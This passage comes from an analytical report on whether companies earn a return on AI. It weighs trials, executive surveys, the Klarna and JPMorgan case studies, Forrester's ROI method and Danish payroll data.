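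Newer types of tool have had larger effects. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised commits by 40%, and the total increase reached 140% once developers also used agents that work alongside them. Upgrading the model within the same tool is a smaller change than adopting a new type of tool. In June 2026, a US export control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of these users. The share of their pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is not a statistically significant difference.

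This was a weak test of the model's quality. More than 90% of the pull requests were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out, and in a sample of 2,019, the developers had approved 95% themselves, so Fable 5 could have written better code without changing this measure. The developers also had the stronger model for only three days before losing it. Still, a company that pays extra for the newest model can't assume that a higher benchmark score means more finished work.

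### From shorter chats to money

Alibaba's 3.2% reduction in chat length can serve as the start of a return calculation. Suppose a retailer buys a similar agent. Each step from the trial's result to profit needs a further assumption:

| Step | Assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chats get shorter | The retailer's chats and agent resemble Alibaba's | 447 seconds instead of 462 |
| Workers handle more chats | Each still deals with about three customers at once, as at Alibaba | 25.3 an hour instead of 24.4 |
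| Each chat costs less | Workers cost $20 an hour, and the retailer schedules fewer hours | 79 cents instead of 82 |
| The saving adds up | There are 10 million chats a year and the effect lasts | About $260,000 a year |
| The retailer makes a profit | The agent costs less than the labour it saves | Break-even at 45 cents per chat the agent attempts |

The last figure is much larger than the saving per chat because the agent attempts only 5.8% of chats, or 580,000 a year. The ROI is about 126% if each attempt costs 20 cents, including software, supervision tools and a share of the set-up cost, and −25% if each costs 60 cents. The calculation also assumes that the customers who gave the agent lower ratings keep buying.

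The effect on chat length is well established, but shorter chats could easily fail to save money. Alibaba paid its workers per chat, including chats the AI agent handled, so shorter chats didn't reduce its wage bill during the trial. To save money, it would have had to cut the rate per chat or stop paying workers for chats the agent finished alone.

### What the trials leave out

Participants rarely pay for the AI they use. Bennett and colleagues gave each participant in the AI group a usage budget of $100 for every three and a half hours of work. For an employee who costs $50 an hour, spending all of it would add 57% to the cost of labour, so output would have to rise by at least 57% to justify it.

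A company that measured only the first task done with AI would miss other costs, which appear when workers have to change what they made. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent or a chatbot that made them write the code themselves. The students with the agent built a more accurate website in less time but understood their code much less well, and they did little better than the chatbot group when they had to extend it without the agent. In a trial with 52 people, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) also reports lower comprehension among developers who used AI, except when they asked it for explanations.

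A trial inside one company can also overstate the gain from AI by slowing down the control group. If employees with AI send more code to colleagues without it, those colleagues spend more time reviewing and less on their own work. This widens the difference between the groups, even though part of that difference is a loss to the company. Comparing whole firms, as Chen and Stratton did, avoids this problem.

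Extra output is worth less if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. Competition can also remove a gain that a trial measured correctly. Some of the extra revenue that Javo brought to a website may have come from rival sites. If the rivals buy sales agents too, each site may return to its old share of customers while also paying for an agent. When every software firm can write code more cheaply, customers can demand lower prices.

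The choice of tasks can bias a result in either direction. A company that tests AI only on its most standard work will find a larger benefit than it would across the whole firm. The tasks in METR's second trial instead understated the benefit, and Bennett and colleagues removed any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt.

Trials that time a fixed set of tasks also miss work that people would not otherwise have done. When 44 respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* described what they used agents for, only one said the work would have happened anyway, just more slowly. Some of the extra work may be very valuable, but much of it had been a low priority. Companies may also have to discover the best uses for themselves. In *Mapping AI into Production*, a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, firms that learned how others had reorganised around AI found 44%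 more uses for it.

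## Surveys of executives and firms

Executives can see whether their company's sales and costs have changed, which most experiments don't measure. But they can't see what would have happened without AI, so their estimates of its effect on profit are partly guesses. Surveys collect these estimates from thousands of companies, and the results depend heavily on who answers and what counts as a return.

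The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed companies about AI since 2017. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 44% said it was scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. But only 37% said AI had contributed anything to earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), about the same share as in 2025. McKinsey classed about 6% of respondents as high performers, meaning they attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and called its impact significant. This share was also unchanged from 2025.

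Even random samples of this size could miss a change of about three percentage points in the 37%. McKinsey's sample is not random, and more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, which are a tiny fraction of all businesses. McKinsey also publishes the wording of some questions but not of the one about EBIT, so readers can't tell whether it asked respondents to subtract the cost of AI.

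### Personal productivity and company profit

In the same survey, 80% of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their jobs said that it had improved their own productivity. McKinsey asked them which effects on a list described their experience, and someone who saves five minutes a week could truthfully choose "improves my productivity". McKinsey did not ask people who don't use AI at work, and 72% of those it did ask were senior managers or executives, so the result is weak evidence about most employees.

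Even if these personal gains are real, they may not raise profit if the employer captures little of the time saved. The sums involved are also small. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 finance executives at American companies in late 2025. Among firms with at least 500 employees, median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $258 per employee, less than the $360 annual list price of one Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. Even if such a firm got back twice that amount, the gain would barely show in EBIT, as with the insurer's claims program.

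Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives to estimate how much AI had raised output per worker and, separately, how it had affected revenue and employment. For 2025, the revenue and employment answers implied a productivity gain of 0.6%, but the direct estimates averaged about three times as much. The researchers think the difference arises mainly because better work can take time to bring in sales. Executives may also overestimate the direct effect, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. If both sets of answers are right, only about a third of the gain in output had shown up in revenue.

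### Operating costs and software built in-house

One in five of McKinsey's respondents, and one in four at technology companies, said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment over the next year. Chui, who co-wrote the report, explains that the price of a token has fallen but the number of tokens companies use has risen faster.

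Coding agents have also given companies an alternative to buying software. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with these agents. This saves the customer money if the licence would have cost more than the engineers, tokens and maintenance that replace it, and the software seller loses the licence revenue either way. The survey didn't measure how much money was involved, and a company that skipped one minor feature counts the same as one that replaced its whole accounting system.

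Respondents reported more financial effects within departments than across whole companies. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut that department's costs over the past year, most of them by 10% or less. McKinsey's chart leaves out respondents who said costs had increased, so it can't show the net effect.

### What other surveys of executives found

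Three other surveys asked about returns in different ways. The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories. Deloitte surveyed 1,854 senior executives in 14 countries in Europe and the Middle East, all at organisations that already used AI daily. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and other economists, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

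| Survey | Dates | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | AI's contribution to EBIT | 37% reported a positive contribution |
| PwC | September–November 2025 | AI's effect on revenue and on costs over 12 months | 30% reported higher revenue, 26% lower costs and 22% higher costs |
| Deloitte | August–September 2025 | For a typical AI use, "how long does it take to realize a return on investment?" | 6% said under a year; most said two to four years |
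| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | How AI had "affected the volume of sales per employee" over three years | 89% reported no impact |

In PwC's survey, 12% of chief executives reported both higher revenue and lower costs, and 56% reported neither. The remaining 32% reported one benefit without the other, so 44% reported at least one. That is close to McKinsey's 37%, but the 44% could include companies with a negative return, such as one whose AI brought in $1 million of sales and added $2 million to its costs.

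Yotzov and colleagues provide the best evidence on typical firms. Their four national panels aim to represent the whole economy, and three of them belong to central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their identities and don't pay them. This matters because, according to research the economists cite, as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups may be impostors.

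To calculate an average, they counted a reported effect of less than 5% as 2.5%, and a larger one as 7.5%. On that basis, AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29% over three years and had almost no average effect on employment. In the United States, the increase in sales per employee was 0.24% over three years, whereas a survey by Baslandze and colleagues at about the same time implied 0.6% in 2025 alone. Both estimates are small and imprecise.

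The question about sales per employee would also miss some returns. An insurer that uses AI to cut its spending on outside contractors makes more profit without changing its sales or its staff, so its executive could correctly answer "no impact". This may be one reason McKinsey found more firms with gains. Another is that its respondents come from larger companies. The later date of its survey can't explain the difference, because McKinsey's EBIT figure was about the same in mid-2025.

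Deloitte's payback times are harder to interpret. ChatGPT was less than three years old when the survey took place, so answers of four years must be forecasts or describe older kinds of AI. Deloitte contrasts the payback times with a normal period of seven to twelve months for technology investments, a benchmark from Amazon's cloud business, which sells such technology. Of respondents using generative AI, 15% said their organisation already had a significant, measurable return, as did 10% of those using agents.

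### The claim that 95% of organisations got no return

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return" on generative AI, which became the most famous figure about returns on AI. The report came from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that works on infrastructure for AI agents. Press reports turned this into a 95% failure rate for AI pilots, and it unsettled investors (Fortune, 2025).

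The research ran from January to June 2025. The team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, collected survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. An early article in Fortune (2025) gave different numbers, 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The 95% figure seems to come from this part of the results:

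| Stage reached | General tools such as ChatGPT | Custom or task-specific tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Organisation piloted them | 50% | 20% |
| Organisation implemented them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The 95% figure covers every organisation that had not successfully implemented a custom tool. Most of them had never piloted one, so they had nothing to earn a return on. In a critique of the claim, Wiblin calculates that a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 out of 20). The 95% figure also does not account for the 40% of organisations that had successfully implemented general tools.

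An unsuccessful pilot may still have produced some return. Challapally and colleagues counted a custom tool as successful only if users or executives had described its effect on productivity or profit as "marked and sustained". A tool that earned slightly more than it cost would fail this test. Werbach, a critic quoted in Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), makes the same point and found no other support in the report for the 95% figure.

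The report allowed little time for success. Another of its definitions, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, required a tool to move beyond the pilot phase and measured its return six months after the pilot. The report itself acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems, in a passage quoted in *Why 95% of People Calling the MIT AI Study a Failure Are Completely Wrong About Enterprise AI* (Penn, 2025). In the worked example earlier, even a project that took 17 months to pay back was worth doing.

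Wiblin's 25% is not reliable either. Goedecke, a software engineer, infers that the percentages come from some or all of the 52 interviews. If all 52 organisations answered, about ten had run a pilot and two or three had succeeded. Even if the organisations were a random sample, which they weren't, three successes in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the success rate. Challapally and colleagues also warn that sample sizes differ between categories, so the 5% and the 20% may not describe the same organisations.

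The report does support the narrower conclusion that, in early 2025, few of the organisations interviewed had made large, lasting gains from custom AI tools, while general chatbots had spread easily. Some made substantial savings, including $2 million to $10 million a year from ending outsourcing contracts. Challapally and colleagues blamed most failures on tools that couldn't remember feedback or adapt to a company's work, and they recommended agents that could. Their own project develops technology for such agents, so they had an interest in that diagnosis. AI products have changed greatly since early 2025, so the report can't show how many deployments succeed in late 2026.

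### A survey in which 92% reported a return

Snowflake's *The Radical ROI of Gen AI*, by contrast, found that 92% of 1,900 business and technology leaders said their generative AI projects had already paid for themselves. Those who had calculated a return put it at 41%. The research firm Enterprise Strategy Group conducted the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, and Snowflake, which published it, sells software for storing and analysing data.

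Snowflake's survey began with 3,324 people and kept only the 57% whose organisations already used generative AI in production. The organisations also had to use tools they could train or adapt with their own data, not just ChatGPT subscriptions. These are roughly the custom tools for which Challapally and colleagues found a 5% success rate. Their figure includes companies that never started, whereas Snowflake's excludes those companies and any that tried AI and gave up.

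Surveys can produce very different success rates from the same facts, depending on which companies they include. Suppose that out of 100 companies, 20 run a pilot and five keep the tool because it pays for itself. The success rate would be 5% among all 100 companies, 25% among those that ran pilots, and 100% among those still using the tool. The two real samples differed in other ways too, but the choice of companies alone could account for much of the gap between 5% and 92%.

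Snowflake also required respondents to have influence over their organisation's AI strategy, so many were judging their own decisions. "Paid for themselves" is a lower standard than the "significant, measurable" return in Deloitte's survey. A project with a 5% ROI would have paid for itself, but its return probably wouldn't count as significant. The 92% figure means that most people running established AI projects considered them worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how likely a company starting one now is to succeed.

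### Why adoption rates differ

Estimates of how many companies use AI vary even more than estimates of returns:

| Source | Date | Who counts as a user | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | May–June 2026 | Organisations with regular use in at least one function | 89% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, US firms | November 2025 | Firms using any technology on a list, weighted by employment | 78% |
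| US Census Bureau | December 2025 | Businesses using AI, each counted equally | 18% |

The last two rows describe the same country a month apart, and weighting explains some of the difference between them. Most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less, so counting every business equally gives a lower rate than weighting each by its number of employees. Yotzov and colleagues note that the Census Bureau's rate in February 2024 was 5% of businesses but 9% when weighted by employment. Applying the same ratio to 18% would give about 32%, still less than half of 78%.

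The breadth of the question probably matters too. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list that included text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counted as an AI user if it used any one of these, and a list can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used something on the list, but only 41% used language models to generate text. McKinsey's trend has a similar problem, because the company has changed its definition of AI use three times since 2017.

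A yes-or-no question about AI adoption also doesn't distinguish occasional from constant use. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) lists several studies of AI's effects on firms that measure only whether a firm has adopted it. A German survey in mid-2026, described in *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026), asked how often firms used AI, and 67.3% used it daily or several times a week. The survey originally covered only firms in the information economy and added others recently, so its result may not apply to German business as a whole.

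Other measures define adoption as spending on AI. Baslandze and colleagues count firms that spent money on AI in the past year, and payment data, such as those from the corporate card company Ramp, count firms that pay AI suppliers. These measures miss free tools and personal accounts. Challapally and colleagues found that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, although employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. Payment data can also include subscriptions that nobody uses, and none of these adoption rates measures returns.

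### Do high performers succeed because they redesign work?

Nearly three-quarters of the high performers in McKinsey's survey had fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. McKinsey presents the high performers' experience as a lesson for everyone else. The gap is too large to be chance, even with only 92 high performers, but it doesn't show that redesigning workflows caused their success.

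Most companies that redesigned work did not become high performers. Applying these percentages to the 92 high performers and 1,429 others gives the following approximate numbers:

| | High performers | Others | Share who are high performers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redesigned workflows | 67 | 357 | 16% |
| Did not | 25 | 1,072 | 2% |

High performance was about seven times as common among companies that had redesigned workflows as among those that had not, but five out of six companies that had redesigned workflows were still not high performers. A company that copied the high performers and did no better would belong to this larger group, which gets little attention in reports on what successful companies have in common.

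Success with AI could also lead companies to redesign their workflows, because a company whose pilot succeeds has good reason to reorganise around it. The share of high performers that had redesigned workflows rose from 55% to nearly three-quarters in a year, while high performers remained 6% of respondents. Good management could explain both the redesign and the profit. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI were already more productive and paid higher wages. Executives who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more inclined to call a change "fundamental" and to credit AI with profits.

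The definition of a high performer can favor less profitable companies because it depends on AI's share of EBIT. Suppose that two retailers, each with $1 billion of sales, both gain $2 million from AI. If one has EBIT of $20 million, AI accounts for 10% of it, and the retailer can qualify as a high performer. If the other has EBIT of $100 million, AI accounts for only 2%, and the retailer can't qualify even though it used AI equally well.

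Deloitte's equivalent group, the "AI ROI Leaders", is the top fifth of respondents on an index of financial return, revenue growth, cost savings and speed. Deloitte reports that these leaders are more likely to name new revenue opportunities among their most important successes with AI. This finding is partly circular, because the index used to select the leaders includes revenue growth.

PwC went further than the other two firms by adjusting for differences between companies, such as industry, size and location. It concluded that the 12% of companies with both higher revenue and lower costs had achieved this by building "strong foundations", such as suitable technology and a clear plan, and by using AI more widely. PwC acknowledges that its method identifies causes only if no other factor affects both these practices and the financial results. Management quality could well be such a factor,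 and PwC doesn't list it among its adjustments. All three firms sell advice on reorganising companies around AI.

Redesigning work may still help, and could relieve the bottleneck in code review that Chen and Stratton found. In the field experiment, startups that learned how others had reorganised then found more uses for AI. This is better evidence than any comparison of high performers with the rest. To find out whether redesign raises profit, a company could give several similar offices the same AI tools and randomly choose which ones also get help redesigning their work.

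### What the surveys agree on

Surveys that include ordinary companies as well as committed users of AI show that use has spread much further than financial gains. In McKinsey's and PwC's surveys, a substantial minority of companies reported some benefit, but few reported a large one. The economists' survey of typical firms found even smaller effects. Most companies' results therefore match neither the 95% headline nor the 92% one. These surveys can't show how many companies lost money, because an executive who reports no effect on EBIT may be describing a small profit, a small loss or a project that nobody measured.

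Executives also agree that larger gains are still to come. In Deloitte's survey, 91% planned to increase AI investment. Respondents to Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the gain they reported for the previous three. The American executives in that survey expected 2.25%.

Executives' record of forecasting AI's effects is a reason for caution. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had done so, and 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. Executives are better at forecasting their company's ordinary sales, which they have years of experience doing. But in one of the panels that Yotzov and colleagues use, firms that expected an extra percentage point of sales growth achieved only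 about half a point more.

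## Case studies of companies that deployed AI

Executives' survey answers are hard to check, but outsiders can compare a named company's claimed savings with its published accounts. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has published an unusually large number of such claims. People on both sides of the debate over whether AI saves companies money have cited it as proof.

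### Klarna's customer service assistant

In February 2024, Klarna launched a customer service chat assistant built on OpenAI's models. The company said the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and expected it to improve profit by $40 million that year, Fortune (2024) reported. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Customers finished their errands in under two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, according to CX Network's *Klarna closer to IPO as AI and automation boost pays off*.

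Klarna took these measurements itself, and they compare the assistant with human agents who may have had harder questions. Easy questions, such as what to do about a forgotten password, take little time whoever answers them. Alibaba avoided this problem in its trial by randomly assigning workers to the AI agent.

In its filing to sell shares in the United States, Klarna reported that its AI assistant saved $39 million in 2024, according to The Information's *Klarna's Measly AI Savings*. By then, Klarna considered the assistant equivalent to more than 800 staff, so the saving was about $49,000 per person. Klarna may have estimated the saving by multiplying the number of agents it thought it had replaced by the cost of an agent. This would overstate the saving if some customers ask the chatbot questions they wouldn't have waited in a queue to ask a person.

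Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that in November 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, raised the company's claim to the work of 853 agents and $60 million in savings. The report gives no period for the $60 million. If it is a total since the launch, the assistant saved $21 million in the first nine months of 2025, a slower rate than in 2024. If it is a yearly figure, annual savings had grown by half.

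Between the two claims, Klarna went back to recruiting people for customer service. It had laid off service workers and paused hiring, and customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions, according to Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said customers should always be able to reach a human, and Klarna began recruiting people to work flexibly, on what he called an "Uber type" model. Leggett called the company "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Klarna replied that satisfaction had not dropped and that customers rated the assistant about as highly as its human agents. Similar ratings are weaker evidence of the assistant's quality if it gets the easier questions.

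According to Klarna's own figures, its AI assistant did more work after the company began hiring people again than before, so the hiring was not the retreat from AI that some accounts describe. Klarna had found that some customer questions still needed a person. Alibaba found the same in almost two-thirds of the chats its agent attempted.

### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna reports customer service and operations as a separate cost line. The annual figures below come from its share-sale filing, as quoted by Fintech Takes (2025). The later figures come from Klarna's *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) and the equivalent statements for the first half of 2026.

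| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $287 million | – |
| 2023 | $240 million | −$47 million |
| 2024 | $203 million | −$37 million |
| January–September 2025 | $155 million | +$7 million |
| January–June 2026 | $112 million | +$10 million |

The fall in costs in 2024 is close to the $39 million that Klarna claimed. But Fintech Takes points out that costs fell by more in 2023, before the assistant existed. If they had fallen by the same $47 million in 2024 without the assistant, Klarna would have spent $193 million that year, $10 million less than it did.

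It is just as defensible to make the opposite assumption, that service costs would have grown as fast as shoppers' purchases through Klarna. Those purchases grew by 15% in 2024 after adjusting for the sale of Klarna's checkout business, according to its *2024 KBAB Annual Report*. At that rate, service costs would have reached $276 million, $73 million more than the actual figure. Klarna's claim falls within the range of −$10 million to $73 million given by the two assumptions, and the accounts don't contain enough information to narrow that range.

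Service costs have been rising since 2025, so any saving now takes the form of slower cost growth. In the first half of 2026, service costs rose by 10% while revenue rose by 35%. If service costs had stayed at the same share of revenue as a year earlier, they would have been about $25 million higher. However, $126 million of the revenue was a gain from selling customers' loans to other investors, which probably generates few customer questions. Excluding that gain reduces the difference to $17 million, some of which could be due to ordinary economies of scale.

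The accounts are consistent with a real saving of tens of millions of dollars a year, but they don't establish a return, because calculating ROI also requires the cost of building and running the assistant. If the $39 million is the saving before those costs are subtracted, the ROI would be 200% with costs of $13 million and zero with costs of $39 million.

Klarna's profit is not a useful measure of the assistant's value, because other items affect profit much more than the assistant's savings do. The $39 million saving was about 1.3% of Klarna's $2.9 billion in expenses in 2024. The other AI savings The Information found in the filing were smaller, such as $4.8 million in a year from automating an engineering task. In the third quarter of 2025 alone, the amount Klarna set aside for loans that customers might not repay rose by $119 million, and the company lost $95 million.

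Employees also received part of the gains. Klarna has roughly halved its staff and raised average pay by about 60% since 2022, from $126,000 to $203,000, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. With the higher average pay, halving the staff cuts the wage bill by only about 19%, instead of 50%. Siemiatkowski says the raises were partly meant to share savings from AI, though average pay would also rise if mostly lower-paid people left.

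Klarna sold its shares at $40 in September 2025, and they fell to a record low of $14.53 after its fourth-quarter results, Mukherjee reported for Reuters. Analysts blamed higher processing and funding costs, which have little to do with customer service. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue reached $1.01 billion and the loss narrowed, but Klarna again missed profit expectations (*Klarna wächst rasant*, 2026).

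### JPMorgan's spending and benefits

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, expects to spend $19.8 billion on technology in 2026, 10% more than in 2025, according to Nguyen and Saini (2026). This figure covers all of the bank's technology, although news reports often present it as the AI budget.

The bank makes its firmest claims about older kinds of AI. Its finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, told investors in February 2026 that machine learning and "analytical AI" had been improving revenue. In *Letter to Shareholders*, Piepszak (2026), the bank's chief operating officer, likewise credits more than ten years of work on machine learning with measurable value in lending, fraud detection and personalisation. Piepszak also describes faster software development and more efficient operations from generative AI, but gives no financial figure for these gains.

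About 150,000 JPMorgan employees use the bank's internal language model each week, and they say it saves them four hours a day, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* (2026). This is the bank's most striking figure and its least reliable. With an eight-hour day, the savings would equal the work of 75,000 full-time employees, worth $6.9 billion a year at $50 an hour and 230 working days. The British Department for Work and Pensions, which used a comparison group, estimated savings of 19 minutes a day. Four hours a week would be much more plausible. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said at the event where the four-hour figure was given that AI's payoff was difficult to measure.

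By July, Dimon was saying that AI had eliminated 30% to 40% of jobs in some divisions, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026) reports that the bank has moved many of the affected employees elsewhere in the company. A transfer saves money only if the bank would otherwise have hired someone for the new job, or if the employee produces more there.

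JPMorgan's total costs show no obvious saving from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, expenses and revenue both rose by 15%, with expenses reaching $27.3 billion, according to Benzinga's *JPMorgan Chase Reports Q2 2026 Results* (2026). The bank therefore spent about as much to earn each dollar as it had a year before. AI may still have helped, since costs might have risen faster without it. Piepszak also wrote that the bank would reinvest its productivity gains in growth. If it does, the return will come as extra revenue, which will be hard to separate from the effects of busy markets and higher fees.

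A bank may not keep even a real gain from AI. Dimon expects competition to pass much of the benefit to customers, and PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher* (2026) reports a warning that technology alone won't guarantee higher returns. A bank may then have to buy AI just to avoid losing business. That can be a good investment because the bank would otherwise shrink, but its profit will not rise.

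Barnum said JPMorgan's bill for tokens was still "a trivial number" in the first half of 2026, but the bank forecast that it would accelerate meaningfully in the second half. The bank had about 1,000 AI uses in development, and about 50 of these were its largest efforts. Barnum wants staff to stop using the most expensive models for simple jobs such as summarising an analyst's report.

### Cost overruns at Uber and new jobs at IKEA

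Token bills became a problem sooner at Uber, which used up its AI budget early and then capped employees' spending. Unlike Klarna, which publicised a benefit more prominently than its cost, Uber's case includes no measured benefit to compare with the spending. The overspending shows that employees wanted the tools, but employees who don't pay for tokens have little reason to stop using them when they are worth less than they cost. Uber may have set the cap because it judged the extra use wasteful, or because nobody had yet worked out what that use was worth.

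At the furniture retailer IKEA, an AI assistant took over routine questions and the company retrained about 8,500 call centre workers, many of them as remote interior design advisers. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) presents this as a better path than Klarna's. Stringham's job is helping companies adopt AI, and the number of people retrained doesn't measure the return. But the case illustrates how AI could produce a return without layoffs. IKEA would gain if the profit from the advisers' sales, after training and salaries, exceeded what the same people would have contributed in the call centre.

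### How a vendor-commissioned study builds its figure

Companies deciding whether to buy AI often see a different kind of case study, about a hypothetical company. Forrester sells these as Total Economic Impact studies, and its Copilot study is typical.

Forrester conducts a survey and interviews customers, whose names Microsoft supplied in this case. It then combines the results into one "composite" company, which can have the best features of several customers and none of their individual problems.

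The next step is to convert time into money. Here is how that works for 1,000 users, with an invented hourly cost of $50 and an invented risk adjustment of 15%:

1. Nine hours a month each is 108,000 hours a year, worth $5.4 million.
2. Forrester assumes that the employer captures half of the saved time, which leaves $2.7 million.
3. The risk adjustment lowers this to about $2.3 million.
4. Three such years, discounted at 10% a year, are worth $5.7 million today.

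Forrester also raises its cost estimates to account for risk, discounts them, and compares total costs with total benefits. Risk adjustment makes the estimate more cautious, but it can't correct for how the interviewees were chosen. Microsoft would be unlikely to list a customer that dropped Copilot after three months, and reducing satisfied customers' gains by 15% doesn't show how many other customers are dissatisfied.

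This capture share, Forrester's "recapture rate", is the assumption that matters most. The published ROI of 116% means that the composite company receives $216 for every $100 it spends. Since halving the recapture rate lowers the ROI to about 57%, saved time must account for about $118 of the $216, and all other benefits for $98:

| Recapture rate | Saved time, per $100 of cost | Other benefits | ROI |
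| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $236 | $98 | 234% |
| 50% (Forrester's assumption) | $118 | $98 | 116% |
| 25% | $59 | $98 | 57% |
| 0% | $0 | $98 | −2% |

Some other assumptions matter nearly as much. Training makes up about 40% of costs, so doubling the cost of training would cut the ROI to about 54%. But training hours, which a company can count in its first month, are much easier to observe than the recapture rate.

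Forrester's estimate of nine hours saved a month is easier to defend. In the randomised trial of Copilot, each licence saved 1.6 hours a week on email alone, or about seven hours a month. Using seven hours instead of nine would lower the ROI from 116% to about 90%. The 116% depends on Forrester's assumptions and is not an average of what Copilot's customers earned, so the study is most useful as a spreadsheet in which buyers replace Forrester's numbers with their own.

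### Cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls, according to Stringham. People sometimes misquote this forecast as an observed failure rate.

Gartner's forecast still has a year to run, and the cases here can't be used to test it. They do show that disappointed companies often adjust their use of AI instead of cancelling it. Klarna kept its assistant and hired people to work alongside it, Uber capped spending, and JPMorgan is steering staff towards cheaper models. McKinsey's survey found more organisations scaling AI in 2026 than in 2025. That is compatible with Gartner's forecast, because a company can cancel four projects out of ten while expanding the other six.

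Testing the forecast properly would require a list of projects that companies had begun by a certain date and a rule for what counts as cancelled. A count of cancellations would miss a failing agent that a company merged into another project, or one that it kept paying for although nobody used it.

A 40% cancellation rate would not necessarily make agents a bad investment either, because the return also depends on how early a company stops the projects it cancels. Suppose a company starts ten projects like the 500-employee example earlier, each of which earns 74% in its first year if it succeeds. If the company stops four of them as soon as it has paid the set-up costs, the ten projects together still earn about 34%. If it runs those four for a full year with no benefit before stopping them, the ten earn only about 5%.

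### What a single company can prove

One well-documented success would refute the claim that AI never pays. Klarna comes close because its service costs have grown much more slowly than its business, though a stricter sceptic could still ask for the AI assistant's full cost and a control group. Case studies are also the best evidence of how employers benefit from savings. Klarna served more customers without a matching rise in service costs. JPMorgan is counting on transferred staff to produce growth, which is harder to verify.

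Case studies cannot establish how common a good return is, however many there are, because a company whose AI failed quietly has no reason to mention it. Suppose 10,000 companies install customer service assistants. If 1% of them do very well, their 100 true success stories will be more than enough to fill vendors' websites and conference programmes, which would look much the same if 50% did very well. Companies also choose when to publicize their results. Klarna promoted its savings while preparing to sell shares, and Leggett wondered how much of its cost-cutting was meant to look good to investors.

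## Company records and national productivity statistics

Case studies leave out companies whose AI projects failed without publicity, but tax, payroll and payment records include them. Researchers have linked these records to data on AI use and compared thousands of firms without relying on executives' estimates of AI's effect. The main difficulty is that better-run and faster-growing firms adopt AI first, and they might have done better than other firms without it.

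### Danish payroll records

Humlum and Vestergaard matched their survey of about 25,000 Danish workers to monthly tax records of pay, hours and occupation. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, customer support and accounting. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with other workplaces, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

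By December 2024, neither comparison showed a change in earnings or hours, and the data rule out average effects above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported large productivity gains. An earlier version of the study was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

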